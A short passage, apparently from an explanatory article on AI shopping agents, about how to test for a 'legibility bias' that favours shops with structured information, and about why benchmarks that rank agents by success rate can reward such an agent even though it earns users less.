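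| The excess disappears when both shops provide the same facts | The agent was reacting to missing information |
| The excess disappears when the agent knows p and c | The agent was misjudging its chances or costs |
| The excess remains in all these runs | The agent has a legibility bias |

The experimenter should decide before starting how large an excess counts as a bias. With enough trials, even an excess of half a point would be detectable, but few users would care about losing 50 cents on a lamp.

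Ordinary benchmarks can't test for this bias, because they measure how often agents succeed but not what they give up. For example, Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave a GPT-5.4 agent 100 hard questions to answer with each of three search services. It answered 25, 25 and 26 correctly, even though the services led it to different evidence and actions. Picking the best service for each question would have given 44 correct answers.

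A benchmark that ranks agents by success rate could even favour a biased agent. Suppose the messy lamp is better by 20 points. An agent that always buys from the structured shop completes 90% of its purchases, for an average score of 70. An agent that always buys from the messy shop completes 85%, but its average score is 0.85 × 100 − 10 = 75. The first agent would rank higher, although the second is worth an average of $5 more per purchase to the user.
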